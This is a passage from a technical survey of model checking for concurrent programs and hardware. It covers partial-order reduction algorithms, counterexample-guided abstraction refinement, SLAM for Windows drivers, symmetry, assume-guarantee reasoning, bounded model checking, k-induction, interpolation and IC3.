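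Source sets still allow some abandoned runs. When the algorithm reverses a conflict, it may store only the first of several steps it needs, and then choose a wrong step after it. The optimal version therefore stores the whole sequence of steps that leads to the reversed conflict, in a structure called a wakeup tree. It explores exactly one run per class and never starts a run that it has to abandon.

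The team compared both versions with the 2005 algorithm, to which they added sleep sets. They used a tool for Erlang, a language whose processes communicate mainly through messages. The numbers include abandoned runs.

| Program | 2005 algorithm | Source sets | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer, 15 threads | 341,832 runs, 56 min | 4,096 runs, 50 s | 4,096 runs, 52 s |
| File system, 19 threads | 4,096 runs, 8.6 min | 64 runs, 19 s | 64 runs, 20 s |
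| One writer, 13 readers | 797,162 runs, 86 min | 8,192 runs, 86 s | 8,192 runs, 86 s |
| Lastzero, parameter 15 | 9,378,091 runs, 25.7 h | 302,587 runs, 55 min | 147,456 runs, 30 min |

Lastzero is an artificial program in which one thread searches an array while the others change it. Most of these programs were written to expose differences between algorithms, so the results for four real Erlang applications are more informative. On those applications, the 2005 algorithm explored between 1.5 and 3.5 times as many runs as the optimal one. Source sets alone came close to the optimum, and maintaining the wakeup trees added at most about a tenth to the running time.

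### Reducing the memory

The optimal algorithm can need exponential memory, although stateless model checking was meant to save memory. Kokologiannakis and colleagues give an example with two conflicting additions to x and N conflicting additions to y. Before the algorithm tries the second order for x, it goes through all N! orders for y and stores a separate sequence for each.

Their own algorithm, TruSt, also explores one run per class, but its memory use grows only linearly with the size of the program. It represents a run as a graph that shows which write each read took its value from. To reverse a conflict, it has to delete some later events from the graph, so several runs could lead to the same reversed run. TruSt reverses the conflict only if the deleted events have a particular form, which they do in exactly one of these runs. It therefore needs no record of earlier runs to avoid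 exploring the same one twice.

An implementation of the 2014 algorithm ran out of memory on this example with N = 8 and a limit of 500 MB. TruSt used 46 MB for both N = 8 and N = 9, and with N = 9 it explored 725,760 runs in 103 seconds. Because its explorations share no data, it can also distribute them over many processors. On one benchmark, using 16 cores reduced the time from more than 2.5 hours to 10 minutes.

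Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2024), in *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction*, achieved polynomial memory use without graphs. Their algorithm, POP, reverses each conflict only once and explores the new order immediately instead of storing it. They compared it with TruSt and the 2014 algorithm on the same machine:

| Program | Runs | 2014 algorithm | TruSt | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
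| Indexer, 17 threads | 262,144 | 827 s, 3,030 MB | 737 s, 89 MB | 400 s, 90 MB |
| Lastzero, parameter 20 | 6,029,312 | 1,829 s, 8,883 MB | 152 s, 85 MB | 786 s, 84 MB |
| Poke, parameter 20 | 2,366,924 | 4,357 s, 22,383 MB | 4,502 s, 90 MB | 2,009 s, 90 MB |
| Two threads with very long runs | 4 | 1.1 s, 441 MB | 1,413 s, 389 MB | 0.9 s, 343 MB |

Neither of the two newer algorithms is always faster. TruSt was about five times as fast as POP on Lastzero, but on very long runs it spent most of its time checking whether its graphs were consistent. Time, not memory, is now the limit for both. When Kokologiannakis and colleagues tested a lock implementation with four threads, TruSt's predecessor filled all 256 GB of the server's memory. TruSt never used more than 50 MB, but it had not finished after 24 hours.

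### When steps conflict

Even an optimal algorithm has to explore every class, and the number of classes can grow exponentially. Indexer has one class with 11 threads, 8 with 12 threads and 4,096 with 15. The twelfth thread inserts three numbers that the first thread also inserts. Either thread can be the first to insert each of these numbers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each further thread in the experiments multiplies the number of classes by eight.

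If all steps conflict, no two orders are equivalent, so this reduction saves nothing. Suppose each of ten processes uses the lock once and then stops. They can enter in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a stateless search needs at least one run for each. A search with a visited set needs fewer than 6,200 states, because the states don't have to record the order in which the finished processes entered. If the lock serves processes in order of arrival, even the steps in which processes start waiting conflict, since each adds an entry to the same queue.

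It can also be hard to decide whether a proposed reduction is valid. *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions* (Enea, Farzan and Klumpp, 2026) studies programs in which any number of threads execute the same code. The programmer proposes a reduction by marking blocks that other threads may not interrupt, or points where all threads wait for each other. Given the pairs of steps that may be swapped, a tool must then decide whether the remaining orders represent all the others. This takes polynomial time if the tool ignores locks and other synchronization. Taking locks into account makes the problem coNP-hard, even with a single marked block, which means it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Enea and colleagues think this probably takes too much computation for practical proof tools.

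When steps conflict, a proof can sometimes replace them with more permissive steps that commute. *Reduction for Structured Concurrent Programs* (Gangamreddypalli, Enea and Qadeer, 2026) does this for a procedure that takes a snapshot of shared memory by reading all cells twice and returning the result only if both readings agree. Every cell has a timestamp that increases with each write. Reading a cell conflicts with writing to it, and other threads' writes can come between the reads in many ways.

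In the proof, each read in the first round may return the current content of the cell or any content with an older timestamp. Such a read can safely be moved later, because a timestamp that was older before a write is still older afterwards. Each read in the second round may return the current content or any content with a newer timestamp, so it can safely be moved earlier. The two rounds can therefore be brought together and treated as one uninterrupted step. If the two readings agree, both must show the current content, since no timestamp is both older and newer than the current one.

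The real reads are a special case of the permissive ones, so the proof also covers the original program. Gangamreddypalli and colleagues also applied their method to the cache coherence protocol FLASH and to a variant of two-phase commit, a protocol that several computers use to agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Civl, the verification tool they extended, could not previously handle these cases. A person still has to invent the permissive steps, and the researchers acknowledge that this takes creativity.

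## Which details of a system can be left out?

Abstraction makes the description of each state smaller, whereas partial-order reduction keeps each description complete and visits fewer states. Abstraction treats many states as one, so the model to be checked can be small even if the original system has infinitely many states. The user then has to work out what a result about the small model implies for the original system.

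### Merging states

An abstraction divides the states of a system into groups, here called blocks, and treats each block as a single abstract state. The usual construction, existential abstraction, follows three rules:

1. A block is initial if it contains at least one initial state.
2. There is a step from block A to block B if at least one state in A has a step to at least one state in B.
3. A block is bad if it contains at least one bad state.

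If no path of the abstraction leads to a bad block, no path of the system leads to a bad state. To prove this, suppose the system has a path from an initial state to a bad one, and replace each state on that path with its block. The first block is initial by rule 1, each step between states becomes a step between blocks by rule 2, and the last block is bad by rule 3. The abstraction therefore has a path to a bad block too, so checking it is sound, meaning that it misses no violation in the system.

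An abstraction can contain paths that the system cannot follow. One step may enter a block at one state, while the next step leaves the block from another. The abstraction joins these two steps into a path, even if the system cannot get from the first state to the second. If such a path leads to a violation, it is a spurious counterexample.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose we merge green and yellow into one state, "go". The step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay in "go" forever. The abstract light therefore violates the requirement that the light always turns red again, although the real light meets it.

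As this example suggests, existential abstraction also works for liveness. Clarke and colleagues state the result for all requirements that apply to every path, provided no block mixes states that the requirement distinguishes. The result does not extend to requirements that some path exists, such as AG EF start, because the abstraction may contain a path that the system doesn't have.

### One round of refinement

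A spurious counterexample shows that the abstraction has merged states it should have kept apart. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses this information to improve the abstraction automatically:

1. Build a first, coarse abstraction.
2. Check it. If it has no counterexample, the requirement holds in the system, and the loop ends.
3. Replay the counterexample in the original system. If the system can carry it out, report it and stop.
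4. Otherwise, find the block in which the replay breaks off, split that block, and go back to step 2.

If each process in the correct two-process lock also has a 64-bit counter that records how often it has used the file, the two counters alone have 2^128 combinations of values. The first abstraction keeps only the positions of the processes. It has nine blocks, from II to CC, and each contains every combination of values for the lock and the counters.

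Some of these combinations never occur, such as process 1 being critical while the lock is free. A tool that builds the abstraction from the program's text doesn't know this yet, so it includes the steps from these states as well. If process 1 is critical, process 2 is waiting and the lock is free, process 2 can enter. The abstraction therefore has a step from CW to CC, and the check of mutual exclusion finds this counterexample:

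II → WI → WW → CW → CC

To replay it, the tool starts with the initial states in the first block. For each later block, it computes which of the block's states can be reached in one step from the states it just found.

- In II, WI and WW, it finds one state each, with the lock free and both counters at zero.
- In CW, it again finds one state. Process 1 has entered, so the lock is taken.
- In CC, it finds no state, because process 2 cannot enter while the lock is taken.

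The replay stops in CW. The lock is taken in the state it reached there, but it is free in every state that has a step to CC. The tool splits CW into two blocks, one with the lock taken and one with it free. The block with the lock taken has no step to CC, so the counterexample disappears.

If the tool splits only this one block, it needs three more rounds. The abstraction can still go from CI to the part of CW in which the lock is free, so CI needs the same split. IC and WC also need it, and the tool ends with 13 blocks. If the tool splits every block by the value of the lock, it needs only one refinement and ends with 18 blocks. In both cases it never uses the counters, and the proof covers all of the roughly 6 × 10^39 combinations of positions, lock and counters.

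A simpler method, cone-of-influence reduction, would also have removed the counters. It finds the variables that can affect the requirement, directly or through other variables, and deletes the rest. However, it keeps every variable that might matter, even if the proof does not need it. Refinement starts with few variables and adds one only when it is needed to rule out a spurious counterexample.

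### Choosing the split

A block can often be split in more than one way. In an example by Clarke and colleagues, a variable takes values from 1 to 12, which the abstraction groups into four blocks of three. The third block contains 7, 8 and 9. The replay reaches only 9 in this block, and only 7 has a step to the fourth block. The split must separate 9 from 7, but 8 can go with either, since the replay does not reach it and it has no step to the fourth block.

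In larger systems, where such states are placed affects how many new blocks the split creates. The tool groups the values of each cluster of related variables separately, so dividing one group can split many blocks at once. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard. Their tool avoids this problem by placing all states like 8 with those like 7, after which a fast algorithm finds the smallest suitable split. This split may create more groups than necessary, but it always removes the spurious counterexample.

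Counterexamples to liveness properties end in a loop, which the tool only has to replay a limited number of times. If a block in the loop contains m states, any real path that visits the block m+1 times must visit one of the states twice, and the system can repeat the part in between forever. The block "go" of the traffic light has two states, so the tool checks whether the real light can stay in "go" for three consecutive steps. The light turns red after green and yellow, so the counterexample is spurious.

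Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design by hand, but it still had roughly 500 registers, and two leading symbolic model checkers failed to verify it. The new tool abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a previously unknown bug. On smaller public designs, the benefit varied. Checking a model of a PCI bus took 546 seconds, compared with 2,343 seconds for the same model checker using cone-of-influence reduction. Two of the other designs took less than a second with either method.

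### Predicates instead of values

Hardware has a fixed number of registers, but a program may use integers of any size and has too many states to divide into blocks one by one. Predicate abstraction instead defines the blocks by a list of conditions on the variables, called predicates. Two states belong to the same block if they are at the same point in the program and satisfy the same predicates. With n predicates, there are at most 2^n blocks for each point in the program, however many values the variables can have.

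Jhala and Majumdar (2009), in *Software Model Checking*, explain the method with a simplified function from a network driver. In slightly different notation, it looks like this:

```
lock = 0
repeat
    lock = 1
    old = new
    if (?)
        lock = 0
        new = new + 1
until new == old
check that lock == 1
```

The question mark stands for a condition that may be true or false on each pass through the loop. The program is correct. If it skips the two lines after the condition, it leaves the loop still holding the lock. If it executes them, it releases the lock and `new` and `old` then differ, so it repeats the loop and takes the lock again.

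Suppose the first abstraction uses only the predicate lock = 1. It omits new and old, so the test at the end of the loop can be either true or false. The model checker finds a path that takes the lock, releases it, leaves the loop and fails the final check.

To replay this path, the tool translates it into a formula, with a new name for a variable each time its value changes:

old₁ = new₀, new₁ = new₀ + 1, new₁ = old₁

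The first two equations come from the assignments and the third from the test that ends the loop. Together they require new₀ + 1 = new₀, which is impossible, so the counterexample is spurious. The equations that contradict each other show which relation the abstraction lacks. The tool drops the index numbers and adds the predicate new = old.

For the second abstraction, the tool uses a theorem prover to work out how each statement changes the predicates. If new = old is true before new = new + 1, it is false afterwards. If it is false before, it may be true or false afterwards, since new may have been one less than old. Only two combinations are possible at the end of the loop: the program holds the lock and new = old, or it does not hold the lock and new ≠ old. The loop ends only in the first case, so the final check always succeeds. If new and old are 32-bit numbers, they have 2^64 combinations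 of values, but the proof needed only two predicates.

The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of predicates. Many tools therefore use Cartesian abstraction, which tracks each predicate separately and ignores the relations between them. This is faster but less precise. It would retain no information about the two combinations at the end of the loop, because each predicate is true in one and false in the other.

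Taking predicates from the contradictory equations works only if the relation appears in the program's text. A more general method cuts the formula in two at some point along the path and computes an interpolant, which is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that occur in both. For a cut just after new = new + 1, one interpolant is new ≠ old. It describes the states at the cut only loosely, but that is enough to rule out the rest of the path.

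An interpolant also shows where in the program a predicate is useful. In experiments on device drivers, tracking each predicate only where it was needed made the refinement loop about ten times as fast. The model checker BLAST combined this with lazy abstraction, which responds to a spurious counterexample by rebuilding only the part of the search after the point where the replay failed.

### SLAM and Windows device drivers

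The best-known application of this method is SLAM, which began at Microsoft Research in early 2000. It was designed to check automatically that a C program correctly uses the interface to an external library, according to Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*. Microsoft applied it to device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to devices such as printers and network cards. Hardware vendors write many of these drivers, and all drivers must follow rules for calling Windows functions. One rule requires a driver to acquire and release a lock in strict alternation.

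SLAM translates the driver into a Boolean program with the same branches, loops and procedure calls. Each variable in the Boolean program is true or false and stands for one predicate. A symbolic model checker searches this program using BDDs. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) explain in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* that this translation suits drivers because most of the rules concern the order of calls, so SLAM has to track only a few predicates about data.

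Microsoft packaged SLAM and the rules as a tool called Static Driver Verifier (SDV). Its first version found an average of one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers that Microsoft had already tested thoroughly. Bugs in sample drivers matter more than most because other developers often copy the code. While developing Windows 7, Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools, and SDV still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

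| | Older driver interface (WDM) | Newer driver interface (WDF) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported defects that were real | 90% | 98% |
| Share of checks without a result | 3.5% | 0.04% |

In another run, SDV checked 100 drivers with a total of 450,000 lines of code against 80 rules. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, or less than 14 seconds each on average. More than 97 percent either proved that the driver followed the rule or reported a bug within the 20-minute time limit.

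The refinement loop was automatic, but much of the work around it was manual, including writing the rules. An early version of the rules led a senior manager to remark, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." Microsoft later produced guidelines that let software engineers and interns write them. Experts in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the version released with Windows 7. When a rule for the newer interface was hard to express, the designers tried to change the interface.

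People also had to write simplified versions of the Windows functions that drivers call. Ideally, a simplified function allows everything the real one can do. If it leaves out some possible result, a proof doesn't cover what the driver does after that result.

SLAM's success was also limited to a certain kind of program. It could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines or prove properties that depend on the structure of data in dynamically allocated memory. It checked only sequential programs, so it could not have found the error in the faulty lock.

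### Why refinement may never end

The refinement loop always ends for a system with finitely many states, because each refinement splits at least one block. In the worst case, every state ends up in its own block. The abstraction is then identical to the original system and cannot have spurious counterexamples.

With unbounded data, there is always another block to split. Suppose a program sets the integers x and y to 0, increases both by 1 any number of times, and then decreases both by 1 until x is 0. It must end with y = 0. The first spurious counterexample skips both loops, and the tool rules it out with the predicates x = 0 and y = 0. The next runs each loop once, and the tool adds x = 1 and y = 1, then x = 2 and y = 2, and so on. The single predicate x = y would complete the proof, but it doesn't appear anywhere in the program. Jhala and Majumdar describe a refinement that runs forever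 in this way.

The problem is that the tool derives facts from one path at a time, and on a single path every loop runs a fixed number of times. *Refining Trace Abstraction using Abstract Interpretation* (Greitschus, Dietsch and Podelski, 2017) shows this with a program in which x counts from 0 to 100 while y remains 42. The tool must prove that x = 100 and y = 42 at the end. On the path that skips the loop, a solver finds that x = 0 contradicts the condition for leaving it, x ≥ 100. On the path with one round, it finds the same contradiction for x = 1. The tool may repeat this for every round of the loop, although x ≤ 100 and y = 42 would be enough for the proof. Solvers tend to miss such general conditions because they are biased toward the shortest contradiction.

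One remedy is to try predicates with small constants first and allow larger constants only if no predicate with smaller ones rules out the counterexample. In the example with x and y, the tool would choose x = y, which contains no constant, before x = 2. With a suitable restriction of this kind, the loop always ends if the available predicates can express a proof.

Greitschus and colleagues build a small program from the statements on the spurious path, including any loops. They analyse it with abstract interpretation, which computes a rough range for each variable and widens it until another round of the loop no longer changes it. In their example, this gives x ≤ 100 in the second round of refinement. If the ranges are too rough to rule out the path, the method returns to the solver, so it can still run forever.

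No remedy can work for every program. If a sound method always finished and proved every correct program correct, it could decide whether any program halts, which Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. In practice, SLAM still reached a definite result in over 96 percent of cases on large classes of drivers.

### Symmetry

Some abstractions never produce spurious counterexamples. For example, if a system consists of identical components, we can merge all states that differ only in which component is in which position.

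All processes of the lock follow the same rules, so the number of waiting processes and whether one process is critical are enough to describe a block. If none is critical, between 0 and n processes are waiting, which gives n+1 blocks. If one is critical, between 0 and n−1 are waiting, which gives n more, for a total of 2n+1.

This abstraction is exact because all states in a block have steps to the same blocks. Suppose a state s has a step to a state t, and s′ is in the same block as s. Some renaming of the processes turns s into s′. The rules are the same for every process, so the renaming also turns the step from s to t into a step from s′ to some state t′. Since t′ differs from t only in the names of the processes, it is in the same block as t. The system can therefore continue along the abstract path from whichever state it reaches in a block, so a replay never stops partway.

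The requirement must also apply equally to all processes. Mutual exclusion does, but "process 1 eventually enters" does not. For a requirement about process 1, we can record process 1's position separately and count only the others, which gives 5n−2 blocks. Since the processes are identical, whatever we prove for process 1 holds for all of them.

| | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
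| Reachable states of the lock | 8 | 6,144 | 11,534,336 | about 6.5 × 10^31 |
| Blocks, counting all processes | 5 | 21 | 41 | 201 |
| Blocks, with process 1 separate | 8 | 48 | 98 | 498 |

A model checker can build the reduced system without first building the full one. Whenever it computes a new state, it replaces that state with a fixed representative of its block, for example by sorting the processes by position, and stores only the representative. Finding the representative is easy for the lock, but in general it can require a lot of computation.

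Symmetry helps even with a lock that serves processes in order of arrival. Renaming the processes can turn any queue of ten waiting processes into any other, so all 3,628,800 queues belong to the same block, and the system again has only 2n+1 blocks. The renaming must apply to both the queue entries and the positions, because both refer to particular processes.

The benefit depends on how many renamings leave the rules unchanged. If all n processes are interchangeable, there are n! such renamings, and a block can contain up to n! states. If the processes form a ring in which each passes a token to the next, only the n rotations leave the rules unchanged, so the number of states falls by a factor of at most n. Giving every process a different priority removes all the symmetry.

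### Replacing the rest of the system by an assumption

When the components are different, we may still be able to check them one at a time. A component often works correctly only if its surroundings behave in a certain way. In assume-guarantee reasoning, we write this condition as an assumption and check the component under that assumption instead of together with the rest of the system.

The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system which contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. For two components M₁ and M₂, the basic rule is:

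1. Show ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the first component guarantees P under the assumption A.
2. Show ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the second component satisfies A without any assumption.
3. Conclude that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The assumption A is an abstraction of M₂. It must allow everything M₂ does at the interface between the components, and it may allow more as long as M₁ still cannot violate P. If A is much smaller than M₂, both checks can be far smaller than a check of the combined system.

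*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) uses a communication channel as its example. The Input component repeatedly accepts an input, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. The Output component repeatedly receives what Input sent, produces an output and acknowledges receipt. The two components take the send and acknowledge actions together. The property to be checked is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

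Input does not guarantee this on its own. If its partner acknowledged without producing an output, Input could accept a second input too early. It needs the assumption that its partner produces exactly one output between each send and the following acknowledgement, and none at any other time. Output satisfies this assumption. The assumption saves nothing in such a small example, but it would stay the same if Output also compressed, encrypted and stored the data.

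People used to have to find a suitable assumption by hand, and the difficulty of doing so limited the method's use. Cobleigh and colleagues automated this step with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown set of sequences. Here, the set consists of the sequences of actions by M₁'s surroundings under which M₁ cannot violate P. L* learns about the set through two kinds of query, which a model checker answers.

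The first is a membership query, which asks whether a sequence belongs to the set. The model checker runs M₁ with surroundings that perform exactly this sequence and looks for a violation. For the channel, "send, output" belongs to the set. "Output" alone does not, because it could come before any input, and "send, acknowledge" does not, because it allows a second input too early.

Once L* has enough answers, it combines them into a small automaton and proposes this as the assumption. The model checker tests the proposal with the two checks of the rule:

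1. If M₁ can violate P under the assumption, the assumption allows too much. L* uses the counterexample to exclude the sequence that caused the violation.
2. If M₁ is correct under the assumption and M₂ satisfies it, the property holds, and the procedure ends.
3. If M₂ does something the assumption forbids, the model checker tries the same sequence on M₁. If this leads to a violation of P, the system has a real error. If not, the assumption is too strict, and L* extends it to allow the sequence.

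The procedure always ends for components with finitely many states. Each automaton L* proposes has more states than the one before, and none has more than n, the number of states in the smallest automaton for the complete set. L* therefore makes at most n−1 wrong proposals. The procedure often stops earlier, because an assumption can be good enough for the proof without being the most permissive one.

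The size of the interface largely determines whether this is worthwhile. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) report in *Learning to divide and conquer* that the approach works particularly well when components influence each other through only a few actions. In one case study, they selected by hand a smaller set of actions for the assumption to mention, and the check used orders of magnitude fewer computing resources than checking the whole system. They also automated this choice. Their tool starts with a few actions and adds more when a counterexample shows that they are needed, much as CEGAR adds predicates.

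Someone also has to decide where to divide the system. The components in a program's text are not always the best choice. Nam and Alur's *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* presents a method that automates this choice too. But if every part constantly depends on the details of every other part, any adequate assumption may be about as large as the component it replaces.

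## What does a search limited to k steps prove?

An abstraction can prove that a requirement holds on all paths, but finding a suitable one may take many rounds. Bounded model checking uses a general-purpose logic solver to search only for violations within the first k steps, and it often finds them quickly. If it finds none, the requirement holds up to step k, but proving that it holds for all later steps takes a further argument.

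### One formula for all paths of k steps

The method describes a path with k+1 copies of the system's variables, one for each state from s₀ to sₖ. Let I describe the initial states, R the steps and Bad the states that violate a safety property. The formula is:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

The formula is true when s₀ is an initial state, a step leads from each state to the next, and at least one of the states is bad. A satisfiability solver (SAT solver) looks for values of the variables that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample state by state. If it proves that there are none, no path of k steps contains a violation. The model checker usually starts with k = 0 and increases k by one each time, so the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one.

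For the faulty lock with two processes, each state needs seven variables, three for each process (waiting, cleared and critical) and one for the lock. For every k up to 5, the solver reports that the formula has no solution. For k = 6, the formula has 49 variables and about 5.6 × 10^14 possible assignments. Exactly 12 of those assignments make the formula true, one for each order in which both processes check the lock before either takes it, and the solver returns one of the 12.

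Solvers rarely have to try many of the assignments. A solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If the formula contains the condition "not x, or y", for example, guessing that x is true forces y to be true. When two conditions force opposite values on the same variable, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict, takes back at least one of them, and adds a new condition that excludes that combination in future. Each new condition can rule out a huge number of assignments, although the running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

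For a liveness property, the formula also requires a step from the last state back to an earlier one, so that the path ends in a loop. For the correct lock, k = 3 is enough to find the loop in which process 1 waits forever:

II → WI → WW → WC → back to WI

Without the step back, the path would prove nothing, because process 2 might leave next and process 1 might then enter.

### Faster than BDDs at finding errors

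Bounded model checking dates from 1999, when Biere, Cimatti and colleagues compared it with the BDD-based model checker SMV in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. They chose examples on which BDDs were known to perform badly. One was a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, which they checked separately for each bit of the result. Another was a circuit that lets several users access a shared resource one at a time, with one cell per user. The table shows results for an improved version of SMV and the SAT solver PROVE.

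| Check | SMV with BDDs | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, bit 7 | 1,741 s, 492 MB | 7 s, 3 MB |
| Multiplier, bit 8 | over 1 GB | 29 s, 3 MB |
| Faulty access circuit, 15 cells | 1,429 s, 702 MB | 1 s, 3 MB |
| Correct access circuit, 7 cells | 6,563 s, 833 MB | 224 s, 8 MB |

In the last row, SMV proved that every request is eventually granted, while the SAT solver showed only that there is no counterexample of length 10. For the multiplier, the SAT results are full proofs, because checking i+1 steps is enough for bit i.

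Companies soon ran their own comparisons, and *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) collected the results. On 17 circuits from Intel, a SAT-based tool solved 14 and a BDD-based tool solved 10, both with default settings. Choosing the variable order by hand could change the result in favour of BDDs. At Compaq, checking the memory system of an Alpha processor for an error 25 steps deep took 62,280 seconds with BDDs and 85 seconds with a SAT solver. At 144 steps, it took 44,550 seconds with BDDs and 10,820 with the SAT solver. The solvers of 2003 usually could not find errors more than about 80 steps deep in a reasonable time.

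### Nothing about step k+1

The formula for k steps has no variables for states after sₖ, so those states cannot affect the solver's answer. The faulty lock passes the check for k = 5 and fails it for k = 6. If the program first ran a 100-step start-up routine, it would pass every check up to k = 105 and fail at k = 106. The correct lock with the same routine would give the same results up to k = 105.

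Every system with finitely many states has a completeness threshold, a number of steps after which a search that has found no violation proves that none exists. For safety properties like mutual exclusion, it is the number of steps needed to reach the state furthest from the start. For the correct lock with n processes, the threshold is n+1 steps. With twenty processes, the formula for 21 steps has 902 variables, and the solver's answer covers all 11,534,336 reachable states.

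But to show that 21 steps are enough, the solver would have to confirm that for every path of 22 steps there is a shorter path to the same state. Ordinary SAT solvers can't handle this combination of "for every" and "there is", and in 1999 Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient method that could.

They suggested using the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. A SAT solver can test this number, and the number is never too small, because a shortest path to a state contains no repetition. But it can be far too large. For the lock with two processes it is 6, when 3 steps are enough. The gap becomes much larger with more processes, because n processes can go through all 2^n combinations of idle and waiting by changing one process at a time. With twenty processes, this gives a path of 1,572,862 steps without a repeated state.

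Even the exact threshold can be too large to search to. For the 64-bit counter, it is 2^64−1 steps. *Experimental Analysis of Different Techniques for Bounded Model Checking* (2003) warns that a bounded check at the threshold may be impossible. But in their 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues describe an analysis of circuit structure that found thresholds as low as 20 for many designs.

### Induction

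Induction avoids long paths by looking at one step from an arbitrary state. A condition P is inductive if it meets two requirements:

1. P holds in every initial state.
2. If P holds in a state, it also holds after every possible step from there.

P therefore holds in every reachable state, however many steps away. A solver can check the second requirement with only two copies of the variables, by looking for a step from a state where P is true to one where P is false.

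If P is "at most one process is critical" in the correct lock, the second requirement fails. The solver finds the same unreachable state that made the first abstraction of the lock give a wrong result. In that state, process 1 is critical, process 2 is waiting and the lock is free. P holds there, but process 2 can then become critical too, which violates P. The query contains no information about how the system started, so the solver cannot rule this state out. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction.

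We can exclude it by adding a second condition, which ties the lock to the critical process:

- At most one process is critical.
- If a process is critical, the lock is taken.

Both conditions hold at the start, and each of the three kinds of step preserves them. A process that starts to wait changes neither the lock nor which processes are critical. A process can enter only if the lock is free, so by the second condition no other process is critical. After it enters, it is the only critical process, and the lock is taken. By the first condition, a process that leaves was the only critical one, so no process is critical when the lock becomes free.

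The two conditions together are therefore an inductive invariant, and they prove mutual exclusion for any number of processes. The second condition is not inductive by itself either. If two processes were in the critical section and one left, the lock would be free while the other was still inside.

An inductive invariant can also hold in states the system cannot reach. With two processes, 12 combinations of positions and lock values satisfy both conditions, but the system can reach only 8 of them. In the other 4, the lock is taken although neither process is in its critical section. The proof still holds because no step leads from these states to a violation.

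### Several good states in a row

In 2000, Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published k-induction, a way to strengthen induction without adding a new condition. It checks whether P must hold in the next state whenever it has held in k consecutive states. It also needs a bounded check showing that P holds in the first k states of every path from the start.

For the lock with two processes, mutual exclusion alone can be proved at k = 3. Just before the violation above, process 1 is critical and process 2 is waiting, with the lock free. In the state before that, process 2 is idle, while process 1 is still critical and the lock is still free. That earlier state can only be reached if process 2 leaves the critical section while both processes are in it, which is already a violation. So a violation can follow two good states in a row, but not three. With n processes, the others can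 start waiting one after another, so the proof needs k = n+1. Twenty processes therefore need k = 21, whereas k = 1 is enough with the added condition on the lock.

Sometimes no k is large enough. If we again add a clock that no process reads, it can tick any number of times in the unreachable state before process 2 enters, so a sequence of good states that ends in a violation can be arbitrarily long. Sheeran and her colleagues therefore required all states in the sequence to be different. With this requirement, the two-process proof succeeds at k = 5, because the clock has only two values.

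With this requirement, k-induction eventually gives an answer for every finite system. But the formula must compare every pair of states on the path, and the number of pairs grows with the square of k. The necessary k can also be as impractically large as a completeness threshold.

### Interpolation

In 2003, Kenneth McMillan found a way to obtain an invariant from failed searches for a counterexample. It uses interpolants, the formulas that some abstraction tools use to find new predicates. The method maintains a set of states S, which at first contains only the initial states:

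1. Ask the solver for a path of up to k steps from S to a bad state.
2. If there is none, cut the formula after the first step and compute an interpolant from the solver's proof. This is a formula about s₁ alone. It is true in every state one step away from S and false in every state that can reach a bad state within the remaining k−1 steps.
3. If the interpolant adds no new states to S, stop. The property holds. Otherwise, add them and go back to step 1.

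At the end, S contains the initial states and every state reachable in one step from a state in S, but no bad state, so it is an inductive invariant. The interpolant may include unreachable states, so a path the solver finds in a later round may be spurious. The method then starts again with a larger k. In a finite system, spurious paths no longer occur once k is large enough, and the method finishes.

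For the lock, the first interpolant could be "no process is critical". The second could be the pair of conditions from the induction proof. A third round would then add nothing, so the search would end after three rounds for any number of processes, while the exact symbolic search needs n+2 images. The solver might also return less convenient interpolants, because they depend on the proof it finds.

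### IC3

Aaron Bradley's IC3 (2011) builds an invariant out of many small conditions and never needs a formula for a path longer than one step. It maintains a sequence of formulas called frames. Frame i is true in every state the system can reach within i steps, and usually in some others. *CIII* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases.

In the first phase, IC3 looks for a state in the last frame from which the system can violate the property. It uses the solver to check whether any state in the previous frame leads there. If one does, IC3 repeats the check for that predecessor, one frame earlier. If this chain reaches an initial state, IC3 has found a real counterexample. If a state has no predecessor in the previous frame, IC3 excludes it. It then removes details from the state's description, so that the description covers more states, for as long as the solver confirms that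 those states are unreachable too. This lets IC3 exclude many states at once.

In the second phase, IC3 tries to move each learned condition to the next frame, which succeeds if the condition still holds after one more step. If two neighbouring frames become equal, that frame is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete. Otherwise, IC3 adds a frame and starts again.

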